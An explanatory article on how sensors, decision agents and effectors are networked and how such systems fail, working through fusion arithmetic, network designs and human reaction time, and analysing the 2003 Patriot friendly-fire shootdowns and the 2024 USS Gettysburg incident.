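# Coordinated multi-agent AI systems: how sensors, decision-makers and actuators are joined, and how the joined systems fail

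## What the parts are and how they are joined

A coordinated multi-agent system is a network of sensors, decision-makers and actuators that exchange information, so that one part can use what another has detected. Examples include missile batteries, fleets of warships, air traffic control, power grids, driverless taxis and teams of software agents built on language models. The parts can usually do more together than separately, but they can also fail in ways that none of them fails alone, because an error in one part becomes an input to another. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how an early error in a robot or vehicle can alter the inputs, internal states or decisions that later stages depend on.

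### One aircraft, from first echo to decision

A *sensor* is a device or data feed that reports on the state of the world. Suppose a radar sweeps the sky every four seconds and picks up an echo 30 km away. The radar sends out a report with the echo's distance, direction and time, and an estimate of the measurement error. One echo proves little, since birds and rain also return echoes. The radar picks up a second echo on the next sweep, a kilometre closer, and a third on the sweep after that. The software now has enough to open a *track*, which is the system's running record of one object's position, motion and, if known, identity.

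The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for keeping the track up to date. The software predicts where the aircraft should be at the next radar sweep, then decides whether a new report belongs to the track. It considers only reports that fall inside a region around the predicted position, called a gate. If several reports could match several tracks, an algorithm either picks the pairing with the smallest total mismatch or weights several pairings by their probability. The software then compares the prediction with the report and corrects the track by an amount that depends on how reliable each is. A report that fits no track may start a new one.

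A pairing mistake differs from an ordinary measurement error. When two aircraft cross paths, the software can swap their identities while still reporting both positions to within a few metres.

Operators identify aircraft partly through *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system that queries an aircraft electronically and treats it as friendly if it sends a valid coded reply. Getting no reply is much weaker evidence of identity, because the aircraft could be an enemy, a civilian one without the right equipment, or a friendly one with a broken transponder. Operators therefore also look at speed, height and route.

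A second radar some distance away detects the same aircraft and sends its reports over a *data link*, the communication channel that carries tracks and orders between units. The receiving software converts the tracks to a common time and coordinate system, works out which of them describe the same object, and merges those. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) lists the same three steps for cars that share what they detect. The result goes into the *common operating picture*, or shared picture, the single representation of the situation from which all participants work.

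A *decision agent* is software or a person that chooses an action from the reports it receives. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, adds that an agent's inputs include messages from other agents as well as sensor readings, and that it has two kinds of goals. It must respect some at all times, such as never firing on a friendly aircraft, while others end once it has reached them, such as stopping a particular missile. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. The *effector* is the part that carries out the action, such as a missile, a vehicle, a circuit breaker or a software tool.

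In this chain, the decision agent receives only the aircraft's track, which reduces all the information used to produce it to a symbol, a label and perhaps a stated margin of error.

### Combining reports, and counting one report twice

*Data fusion* means combining reports from several sensors into one estimate. Take two radars that measure the distance to the same aircraft, the first with a typical error of 100 m and the second with 50 m, and assume that their errors have nothing to do with each other. The standard rule, which Gammelli and colleagues derive from probability theory, weights each report by the inverse of its squared error. The better radar gets four fifths of the weight and the poorer one a fifth. If they report 30,000 m and 30,100 m, with the larger figure coming from the better radar, the fused distance is 30,080 m. The squared error of the result is

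σ² = (σ₁² × σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (10,000 × 2,500) / 12,500 = 2,000,

and the square root of that is about 45 m. Even the poor radar has helped, if only by 5 m.

Suppose the second report is a copy of the first. Both have an error of 100 m, but the software treats them as independent, so the same formula gives a squared error of 5,000, or an error of about 71 m. The true error is still 100 m because the copy adds no new measurement. With ten copies, the stated error would fall to 32 m. The fault is hard to spot because the copies change the stated confidence but not the position on the screen.

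Exact copies are the extreme case of correlated errors. If two reports each have an error of 100 m and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of their average is about 87 m, but the formula for independent errors still gives 71 m.

Networks produce such overlap without anyone intending it. Suppose radar A sends a track to a neighbouring unit, which merges it into its own track and sends the result to headquarters. Headquarters has also received A's track directly. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists this kind of relaying as one cause of such overlap among drones that exchange tracks, along with shared starting estimates, overlapping observations and identical assumptions about how targets move. Graf (2026) writes in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that independence routinely fails in collective systems,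 where engineers most want to compare each member's contribution.

The cautious remedy is *covariance intersection*, which Gammelli and colleagues trace to a 1997 paper by Julier and Uhlmann. For a single quantity it replaces the formula above with

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²,

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and the software picks the value that gives the smallest error. Because the two weights add up to one, the result never contains more than one report's worth of evidence. Two reports of 100 m give 100 m, whatever ω is, and this is the right answer for a copy. The guarantee holds for any degree of overlap, provided that each report states its own error honestly. A radar that understates its error will mislead this method too.

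Covariance intersection loses some precision that the system could have had. For the two independent radars of 100 m and 50 m, the best choice is ω = 0, which ignores the poorer radar and gives 50 m instead of 45 m. In their lecture slides, *Safe Fusion*, Gustafsson and Hendeby treat dropping the worse report as the very conservative option and covariance intersection as less conservative. The difference shows in more than one dimension. Suppose one radar is good to 50 m north–south and 200 m east–west, and the other is the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 69 m in both directions, a far better fix than either radar gives alone. If the reports were in fact independent, the ordinary rule would have given 49 m. More generally, according to *State Estimation* (2026), the method treats all its sources as wholly correlated and cannot use any independent information they may contain.

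Overconfidence is more worrying than excess caution because the gate around a track shrinks with the stated error, so a track with too small a margin can exclude the reports that would have corrected it. A test in *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) held the error of each local track fixed and raised only the correlation between them. Fusion that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident, and the true position fell inside the stated margin less often. Covariance intersection stayed cautious throughout the range. The direction of the effect follows from the arithmetic, but the data were simulated and well behaved, so the test gives little indication of its size in a working network.

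The units can avoid this dilemma by all starting from the same earlier estimate and sending only the information their own sensors have added since. The receiver can then sum these additions and get exactly the result it would have got from the raw data. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of two drones and a ground station. The method works only as long as all three agree on the starting estimate.

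### Late reports

If a report on an aircraft flying at 250 m/s takes eight seconds to arrive and the receiver treats it as current, the picture shows the aircraft 2 km behind its real position. That error is forty times that of the better radar above, and improving the radar would not reduce it.

The first defence against late reports is to stamp each one with the time of measurement and ignore the time of arrival. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a radar packet stamped 1.000 s that arrives at 1.030 s. An object moving at 250 m/s travels 7.5 m in those 30 milliseconds, which is harmless for most purposes, but the same rule applies to a delay of eight seconds. The software keeps a short history of its estimates. When a late report arrives, the software goes back to the moment of measurement, inserts the report there and recalculates forward to the present. If the report is older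 than the stored history, the software can discard it or use it with a larger assumed error.

The timestamp corrects most of the error, but not all of it. To update an eight-second-old position, the software usually assumes that the aircraft has flown straight on since then. An aircraft that began a turn at about 1 g just after the measurement is now about 320 m to the side of that line. The clocks must also agree. A clock that is one second off shifts every report by 250 m along the line of flight, always in the same direction, so averaging more reports from that unit will not help.

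Stale reports can also create duplicate tracks. If the fused track has an error of 45 m and a new report has an error of 50 m, a gate that keeps 99 per cent of true matches reaches about 200 m from the predicted position. A report that is 2 km out of place falls far outside that gate, so the software may open a second track and show one aircraft as two.

### Four ways of joining the parts

With *one centre*, all sensors send their data to a single place, which combines the data into one picture and issues the orders. Gammelli and colleagues call this the statistically efficient arrangement, since the centre can weigh all the evidence at once. If a sensor or its link fails, the system loses the area that only that sensor covered. If the centre fails, the system loses everything that depended on combining the sensors' reports, even though the sensors still work. A backup centre helps unless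 the same fault disables it too. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault disables several parts that were meant to be independent, as when two computers running the same program both fail on the same input.

There is some dispute about how well a central estimator copes with brief sensor faults. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026), which proposes its own decentralised method for robots underground, argues that central fusion can adjust to a lasting fault but updates its error estimates too slowly for a brief one, and that separate local estimators do better. Gammelli and colleagues, however, describe an ordinary estimator that raises a sensor's assumed error as soon as its readings stray from the predictions, as a camera's might in heavy rain, and lowers it again afterwards. That procedure does not require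 a local estimator, so the weakness probably lies more in how people have tuned many central systems than in their being central.

In a *hierarchy*, local units fuse data from their own sensors and pass finished tracks upward, while orders come down. Sending tracks takes far less bandwidth than sending raw data. If a local unit fails, the level above loses that unit's sector. If a link fails, the unit can keep working from its own picture, but that picture and the one above begin to diverge, and each side may continue to treat its own as the shared one. If the top fails, the local units keep working without coordination, and two of them may fire at the same target while another target gets through. Even when nothing fails, a finished track gives the receiver the least room to correct a mistake made lower down, because the raw data stays behind.

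*Peers* exchange data directly and have no centre. The system loses a node's sensors and effectors when that node fails, but data can often take another route around a failed link. Connecting every pair of ten units takes 45 links, compared with nine if one unit serves as the centre, although a sparser mesh is usually enough. Rerouting also brings old information back to its source, where it can be mistaken for new information. The drones in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* therefore share only a position and its error for each target, and merge these estimates by covariance intersection.

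A subtler loss occurs when a peer network splits. In one scheme that Gammelli and colleagues describe, each node repeatedly averages its new evidence with its neighbours' and then multiplies the average by the number of nodes to recover the total. If ten nodes split into two groups of five but keep multiplying by ten, each group counts its own evidence twice. Where that evidence supports an error of 100 m, the nodes will report 71 m, the same false gain as with the copied report.

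The fourth arrangement is a *common board*, a store that all agents read and write. Adding an agent is easy because the agents don't need information about one another. If an agent fails, its entries stay on the board and go out of date, and a task it had claimed may still look taken when no agent is doing it. If an agent's link to the board fails, the agent works from an old copy and its updates don't reach the board. If the board itself fails, all the agents lose their shared information at once, as they would if a centre failed. A wrong entry reaches every agent directly because they all read the same board. Two agents that read the board at the same moment can also take the same free task, unless a rule makes one of them wait.

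Real systems mix these forms. Gammelli and colleagues sketch a road intersection where each car fuses its own sensor data centrally, a roadside server merges the cars' tracks, and neighbouring cars briefly work as peers when the network has spare capacity. When the network is congested, the cars fall back to sharing tracks and merging them cautiously.

The connections in a system determine which parts can communicate with each other, but little more. Sifakis argues, without testing the claim, that the protocols technology companies now offer for connecting software agents provide channels but leave open what the agents should communicate, why they would do so and how to make the exchange reliable. The point also holds for older networks, where a data link can deliver every message on time, including those that report a wrong track.

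### What joining is supposed to gain

Advocates of integration usually cite wider coverage, cross-checking, freedom to choose among effectors, and speed. Each benefit depends on a condition that the network alone does not provide.

Sensors can cover a wider area together only if they all use the same coordinates. If a radar's mounting slips by one degree, the radar misplaces an aircraft 30 km away by more than 500 m. Gammelli and colleagues warn that temperature, wear and software updates shift sensors' alignment over time, so aligning them once is not enough.

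Cross-checking depends on sensors failing independently and on their coverage overlapping. Suppose that each of two sensors misses one aircraft in ten. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same aircraft once in a hundred times. If half of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as weather or faulty software, both miss it a little more than five times in a hundred. The second sensor then reduces the misses to about half, while a designer who assumed independence would expect a reduction to a tenth. Placing sensors farther apart lets them watch more sky in total but reduces the area they share, and where only one sensor can see, no other sensor can check it.

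To pick the best-placed effector, the decision agent needs current information about the target and about the location, readiness and task of each launcher or vehicle on its own side. It also needs the authority to choose. If it is unclear which of two agents has that authority, both may send an effector, or each may defer to the other and send none.

The system's speed depends on its slowest step. Faster links and software help until the slowest step is a person's decision. After that, the system can get faster only by giving that person less time or removing them from the decision.

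### How many seconds remain for a person

A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action, and *on the loop* if the machine acts unless they stop it. Both arrangements can have the same screen, the same operator and the same time to respond, but if the operator does nothing, the machine acts only when the operator is on the loop.

How long the operator has is a matter of subtraction. Imagine a site that defends itself with interceptor missiles and must stop an attacker at least 5 km out. The figures here are round ones chosen for the arithmetic and describe no real weapon. The radar needs eight seconds to collect the three echoes that open a track. Classification, including the IFF query, takes 12 seconds. The data link and display add two. The effector's own delay is eight seconds, of which three go on launch and five on the flight to the meeting point. The machine's share is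 then 30 seconds, and the person gets what is left:

time for a person = (distance at first echo − 5 km) / speed − 30 s.

| Attacker | Distance at first echo | Speed | Time until it is 5 km out | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at medium height | 30 km | 250 m/s | 100 s | 70 s |
| Same aircraft, flying low and seen late | 15 km | 250 m/s | 40 s | 10 s |
| Fast missile | 30 km | 1,000 m/s | 25 s | none (5 s short) |

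In seventy seconds, a person can ask another unit a question and get an answer. Ten seconds is enough to press a button but probably not to telephone someone and ask what their radar shows. If the data link takes eight seconds instead of two, only four of those ten seconds remain. Against the fast missile, this system is too slow even without a human decision. If engineers cut the machine's share of the time from 30 seconds to 24, the interceptor could arrive in time, with one second left for a decision. A person can then do little more than decide in advance whether to leave the automatic mode on.

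The table also shows why people join such systems. A second radar 20 km further out on the attacker's path detects the low aircraft 35 km from the site, which gives the operator 90 seconds instead of 10. For most of the extra 80 seconds, no local sensor can confirm the second radar's track.

An operator given more time may still check poorly. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is more likely when the picture is crowded and time is short. Even a careful operator who sees only the track that the software used can judge whether the recommended action fits that track, but cannot tell whether the track itself is wrong. To check the track, the operator needs a source that did not feed the picture, and time to consult it.

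When the automation fails or its output is too uncertain to act on, a *fallback* has to take over. This can be a person, a simpler system or a safe state. A person makes a poor fallback if the handover comes with four seconds left and no explanation. A *safe state* is a condition that the system enters by itself when it cannot continue, such as stopping or disconnecting. Which state is safe depends on the surroundings. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop as a car can. A missile battery can hold its fire, which protects friendly aircraft but leaves the site open to a real attack. A circuit breaker that disconnects an overloaded line protects that line but pushes its current onto the neighbouring ones. Even when every breaker works as designed, those lines can overload and disconnect in turn. This is a *cascade*, a sequence in which each part's response to a failure causes the next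 failure.

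## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: seconds to stop an automatic decision

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries engaged eleven targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, whose three airmen died. In both friendly-fire incidents, the screens showed a hostile missile where there was none, and the Patriot crew had a minute or less to discover the mistake.

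### How a battery fired

A Patriot battery had a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, a cabin on a truck where two soldiers sat side by side, each with a radar screen. Riggs (2004), who travelled with a Patriot battalion for the Dallas television station CBS 11, reported in *Blue On Blue* that one soldier selected a track with a joystick to start identifying it, and the other, the tactical control officer, was responsible for the decision. A battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central, linked several batteries and could confirm their tracks and give them orders.

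The battery's computer classified each track by its flight profile and by other signs, such as whether it answered the IFF query. A ballistic missile follows a high arc, for example, while an anti-radiation missile flies towards a radar by homing in on its transmissions. The programmers had to decide how closely a track must match each pattern. Wide limits allowed the computer to recognise unfamiliar missiles but also caused it to classify some aircraft as missiles.

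In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, describes the battery's two modes. The operator was in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, where the battery would fire unless somebody stopped it. The crew could also abort a missile already in flight.

The automatic mode's control logic came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where a computer is much more likely to misidentify something. Hawley's main criticism is that the mode was all or nothing and gave the crew few chances to influence an engagement as it unfolded. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic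 mode. Crews switched it on in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to approve each step. After that war, the Army came to rely on it.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 m. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, gives the fullest public account of the shootdown. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile killed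 both airmen instantly.

The board describes the launch as the crew's decision, not an automatic launch that people failed to stop. The computer displayed the symbol that identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

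The crew's only quick check, IFF, failed. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded, which the board counted as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have helped, though. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it was a common-cause failure that would have prevented a reply in either mode.

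The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links they lacked. They could not see the wider air picture, and the board suspected that the poor connection had also made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes.

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The board believed that the computer would have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, a missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar while they waited. They had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

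US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also blamed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the battery's isolation and the planning of aircraft routes. This wider list seems more useful, since transponders fail in war and a safe system has to allow for that.

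### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers in standby. A battery in automatic mode then could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. This put a person back in the decision to fire, but an order to prepare the launchers now also allowed them to fire.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relates Central Command's summary of what happened. One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded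 that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the operators at the other sites more confident that the track was a missile.

According to Riggs, whose account of the engagement rests partly on unnamed Army sources, the symbol on the second battery's screen indicated that several batteries were tracking a ballistic missile. The computer had calculated a launch point inside Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. The crew had seen many false missile tracks since arriving in Kuwait, but this one looked different from all of them.

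It is unclear whether anyone decided to fire. In the Post's account, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. Hawley's version is more likely, because Riggs's sources also describe an order to ready the launchers that set off an automatic launch.

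The crew could have pressed a tab on the display to check whether the track's speed matched a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the battery's missiles had launched before anyone could read the data. None of the accounts gives the exact number of seconds, and none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not reconstruct the sequence precisely.

About 160 km to the south, another battery of the same battalion had more time. Its screen showed the other F/A-18 as an unknown object and then suddenly as a second ballistic missile. Despite an order to launch, the officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. If Riggs's sources are right, the system contained the information needed to reject that track.

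The sources also disagree about what the crew that shot down White had on their screens. Central Command says the radars detected his aircraft and the operators mistook it for a missile. Hawley says there was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. In that account, the interceptor, a PAC-3, flew towards the reported missile, switched on its own seeker, found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18 nearby. The difference matters for the speed check because a real aircraft's speed would have shown that it was not a missile, whereas a false track might have had any speed.

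An Army board later held that there had been enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did well against the weapons it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the panel judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, an article in Arms Control Today, cites a spokesperson who said the batteries let six more Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going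 to land.

The targets were easier than the Scuds of 1991. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) reports the assessment of Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that the missiles were slower and that Patriot had failed to cope with Iraqi cruise missiles flying close to the ground. The Defense Science Board accepted part of this but replied that the targets' short range and the need to intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude had made the task harder. Nine successes are also a small sample. A system that stops only 72 per cent of missiles has about a 5 per cent chance of stopping nine in a row.

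The two friendly jets made up 18 per cent of the engagements but a tiny share of the coalition's sorties, which numbered about 41,000, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. Suppose a computer recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 2,000 for a missile. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it raises nine correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms are right. In a mass attack with 100 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be right. The Army had trained its crews to trust the software as they would need to in a mass attack, but in this war almost everything in the air was friendly.

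*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's developers that the computer misclassified tracks, and that neither the software upgrades nor the training had fully dealt with the problem. Hawley attributes the crews' trust in the system partly to automation bias, but he puts much of the responsibility on decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for its rote drills and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

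After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask permission, so the rule could have left the troops undefended, but no more missiles came. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe. Operators using it must explicitly approve each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). They can ready a launcher without also permitting it to fire, whereas in April 2003 one action did both. The setting gives them no extra time, however, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar errors in tests when events departed from the script.

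### Would more integration have prevented the losses?

The Defense Science Board thought poor integration was a large part of the problem. The Army's Patriot batteries, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships each held part of the air picture, but they lacked adequate links and an adequate way to match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its connection to its own battalion was weak.

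The Tornado is the best example of how a wider network could have helped. ZG710 was on a planned mission and was following the published speed and height procedures for its return, so people elsewhere had reason to expect a friendly aircraft there. The British board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. But the network would have had to match the battery's "missile" with an aircraft reported by someone else, and the crew would have needed the answer within the minute they had. If the matching had failed, the screen could have shown a friendly jet and a hostile missile side by side.

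Better communication between people might also have helped. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. A written warning would have been enough, without a faster data link. In Kuwait, Riggs watched a contractor burst into a battalion's operations centre, shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18.

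The two batteries and the command post involved in shooting down the F/A-18 were already exchanging reports, which counts against the general claim that more integration would have prevented the losses. The exchange strengthened the error because all three relied on Patriot radars and software. As an illustration, suppose that the odds are 100 to 1 against a missile before any report, and that a missile symbol is ten times as likely to appear when a missile is there as when it is not. One report brings the odds to 10 to 1 against, and three independent reports bring them to 10 to 1 in favour. If all three reports come from the same fault, they count as only one, and the odds remain 10 to 1 against. The operators had no display that showed whether the reports were independent.

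A larger network of the same kind could have sent the wrong track to more launchers. A network with a different source could have helped, such as an air controller following White's flight or a sensor that could detect missile launches and had detected none. Integration would therefore probably have improved the Tornado's chances, but its effect on the F/A-18's chances would have depended on what was connected and whether anyone had time to compare the sources.

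An episode on 3 April is also evidence against blaming isolation alone. According to Riggs's sources, the battery from the F/A-18 engagement had lost contact with the command post, and its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing. The tracks were apparently friendly aircraft.

Several of the proposed remedies needed little integration. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors, for Mode 4 to be repaired and for operators to have more control. Any of these might have saved the Tornado at much lower cost than a network joining all the services.

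### Any radar, any launcher

The Army has since built such a network for air defence. In a traditional Patriot battery, the radar reports to its own control station, which commands its own launchers. With the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), made by Northrop Grumman, every connected radar instead sends its target data to the whole network, and a crew can assign the target to any connected launcher, according to the Polish defence site Portal Obronny in *Pierwsza operacyjna bateria Patriot z IBCS w US Army*. If a radar or command post is lost, others can take over the tasks they are able to perform. The Army has also linked IBCS experimentally with other services' composite tracking networks, as the U.S. Department of Defense describes in *Experimenting With Joint Interoperability at Project Convergence Capstone 4*. The Navy's shared track network works on a similar principle.

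A distant radar can give crews more time against low-flying targets, but they may have no sensor of their own to confirm its track. Connected radars can also cover directions outside the sector that a single Patriot radar watches. Portal Obronny notes that an intercept still depends on the quality of the track and the availability of the network.

The flight tests have mainly checked whether the chain works. In a November 2022 test, a Patriot interceptor hit a target representing a cruise missile with no Patriot radar in the network. *First full set of IBCS delivered with testing to start next year* (Shephard Media) reports that the Army flight-tested the system with a new radar, LTAMDS, in November 2023. An August 2025 test used hardware from the first production series. IBCS used LTAMDS data to track and classify a simulated aircraft or cruise missile, and a newer Patriot interceptor engaged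 it successfully, according to a company statement reported in *Integrated Battle Command System tested by U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2025). On 2 October 2025, soldiers destroyed two manoeuvring targets at the same range, White Sands in New Mexico.

These results are good evidence that one unit's launcher can hit a target found by another unit's radar, but weak evidence about the failures of 2003, because the testers sent up the targets to be shot down. A test closer to the Tornado's case would put a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder among real targets, give several radars the same wrong classification, and measure how often the crew held fire.

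The Pentagon approved full-rate production of IBCS in April 2023, according to the U.S. Army's *Army integrated air and missile defense system achieves full rate production*. The first operational American unit received the system at Fort Bliss, Texas, in December 2024. Poland declared its own system operational in December 2025, ahead of any American Patriot battery. Portal Obronny reports that a battery in South Korea has since become the first in the US Army certified on IBCS, but the date it gives, 18 November 2026, is still in the future and must be a mistake. By October 2026, Northrop Grumman was describing IBCS as fielded for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The company also had a $21 million contract for two prototypes of a more mobile command post, due by June 2027, according to Eurasia Review's *Northrop Grumman Selected To Build New Variant*.

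### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM) stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It said the cause was under investigation. Jennings (2026) noted in *Iran conflict 2026* that neither CENTCOM nor the Kuwaiti defence ministry had named the unit that fired.

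Unnamed sources soon told the Wall Street Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine that a Kuwaiti fighter had probably shot down the three U.S. F-15Es, according to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. The Journal's sources said a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. CENTCOM declined to comment further. The investigation was still open when Ryan wrote, and none of these accounts includes its findings. If the press reports are correct, a fighter pilot fired the missiles, and the losses are not evidence about the automatic mode of a Patriot battery. It would still be unclear which tracks and identifications reached that pilot.

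## USS Gettysburg in 2024: a fleet's shared picture that was wrong

At 02:25 local time on 22 December 2024 (23:25 UTC on the 21st), the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired a missile over the Red Sea at an American F/A-18F that was coming in to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The two airmen ejected before the missile hit. Within about a minute, *Gettysburg* fired at a second F/A-18F and narrowly missed. *Gettysburg* was running the carrier group's air defence that night and belonged to two networks that are supposed to give every ship and aircraft the same picture, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 could not see the wider air picture.

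The fullest public account is a 152-page Navy investigation, released in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times quote it at length.

### One track from many radars

The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is the more tightly joined of the two networks. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory conceived it in the early 1970s. A prototype had its first critical experiment at sea in 1990, and the Navy made CEC a formal programme in 1992. It joins the air-search radars of ships and of the E-2D Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar aircraft.

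Suppose a cruiser, a destroyer and an E-2D can all detect the same aircraft. In most networks, each unit builds a track from its own echoes and sends the result to the others. With CEC, each unit sends the measurements themselves, with their times and expected errors.

The measurements don't line up at first, because there are small errors in each unit's estimate of its own position and its radar's direction. The units compare their measurements of aircraft that several of them detect, and adjust their coordinates until the measurements agree. Navy engineers call this step gridlock. *From NTDS to JADC2* (2026), a blog article on naval data fusion, warns that GPS jamming brings back navigation errors that gridlock had suppressed for airborne radars.

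Every unit then runs the same software on the same measurements and so produces the same track, which the Navy calls a composite track. The units form a peer network in which each does the processing that a central node would otherwise do, so if one ship is lost, the others lose only its radar data. The units also avoid counting evidence twice, because they don't treat one another's finished estimates as new reports.

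Combining measurements helps most with targets that a single radar detects only occasionally. If a radar detects a small, low-flying missile on half its sweeps, it has a one-in-eight chance of missing the missile three times in a row. With two such radars, the chance that both miss it on all three sweeps is one in 64, provided their misses are unrelated.

If the composite track is accurate enough, a ship can fire at a target that its own radar has not detected. This is valuable because the curve of the Earth hides distant low-flying missiles from the ship's radar. A radar 15 m above the waterline can detect a missile flying 5 m above the sea only within about 25 km, a distance the missile covers in 90 seconds at 280 m/s. An E-2D at 7,500 m has a line of sight to the same missile from more than 350 km away, although clutter and the radar's power may prevent detection at that range.

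Navies have shown several times that this works. In 2014, American ships with the Aegis combat system, which joins a ship's radar, computers and missiles, shared data to destroy cruise-missile targets. In September 2016, testers relayed target data from an F-35 fighter through a ground station to an Aegis system, which used the data to launch a missile. In tests with the US Navy in 2022, the Japanese destroyer *Maya* tracked a ballistic missile, which another destroyer, *Haguro*, shot down. Like the Army's tests of IBCS, these tests provide little evidence of how the network treats a friendly aircraft.

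The Navy also tests on land whether its ships' systems agree about what is in the air. *The Navy Distributed Engineering Plant (DEP) Bottom Up Review* (Foster, Flory and colleagues, 2009) describes a chain of laboratories that ran four or five real combat systems together on simulated radar input and simulated data links. Engineers fed the same scripted air battle to all the systems simultaneously and checked whether they kept a common picture. Operators did very little during a run because the engineers wanted to observe the software. These tests are a sensible way to find software faults, but they can't show whether a tired crew would notice one.

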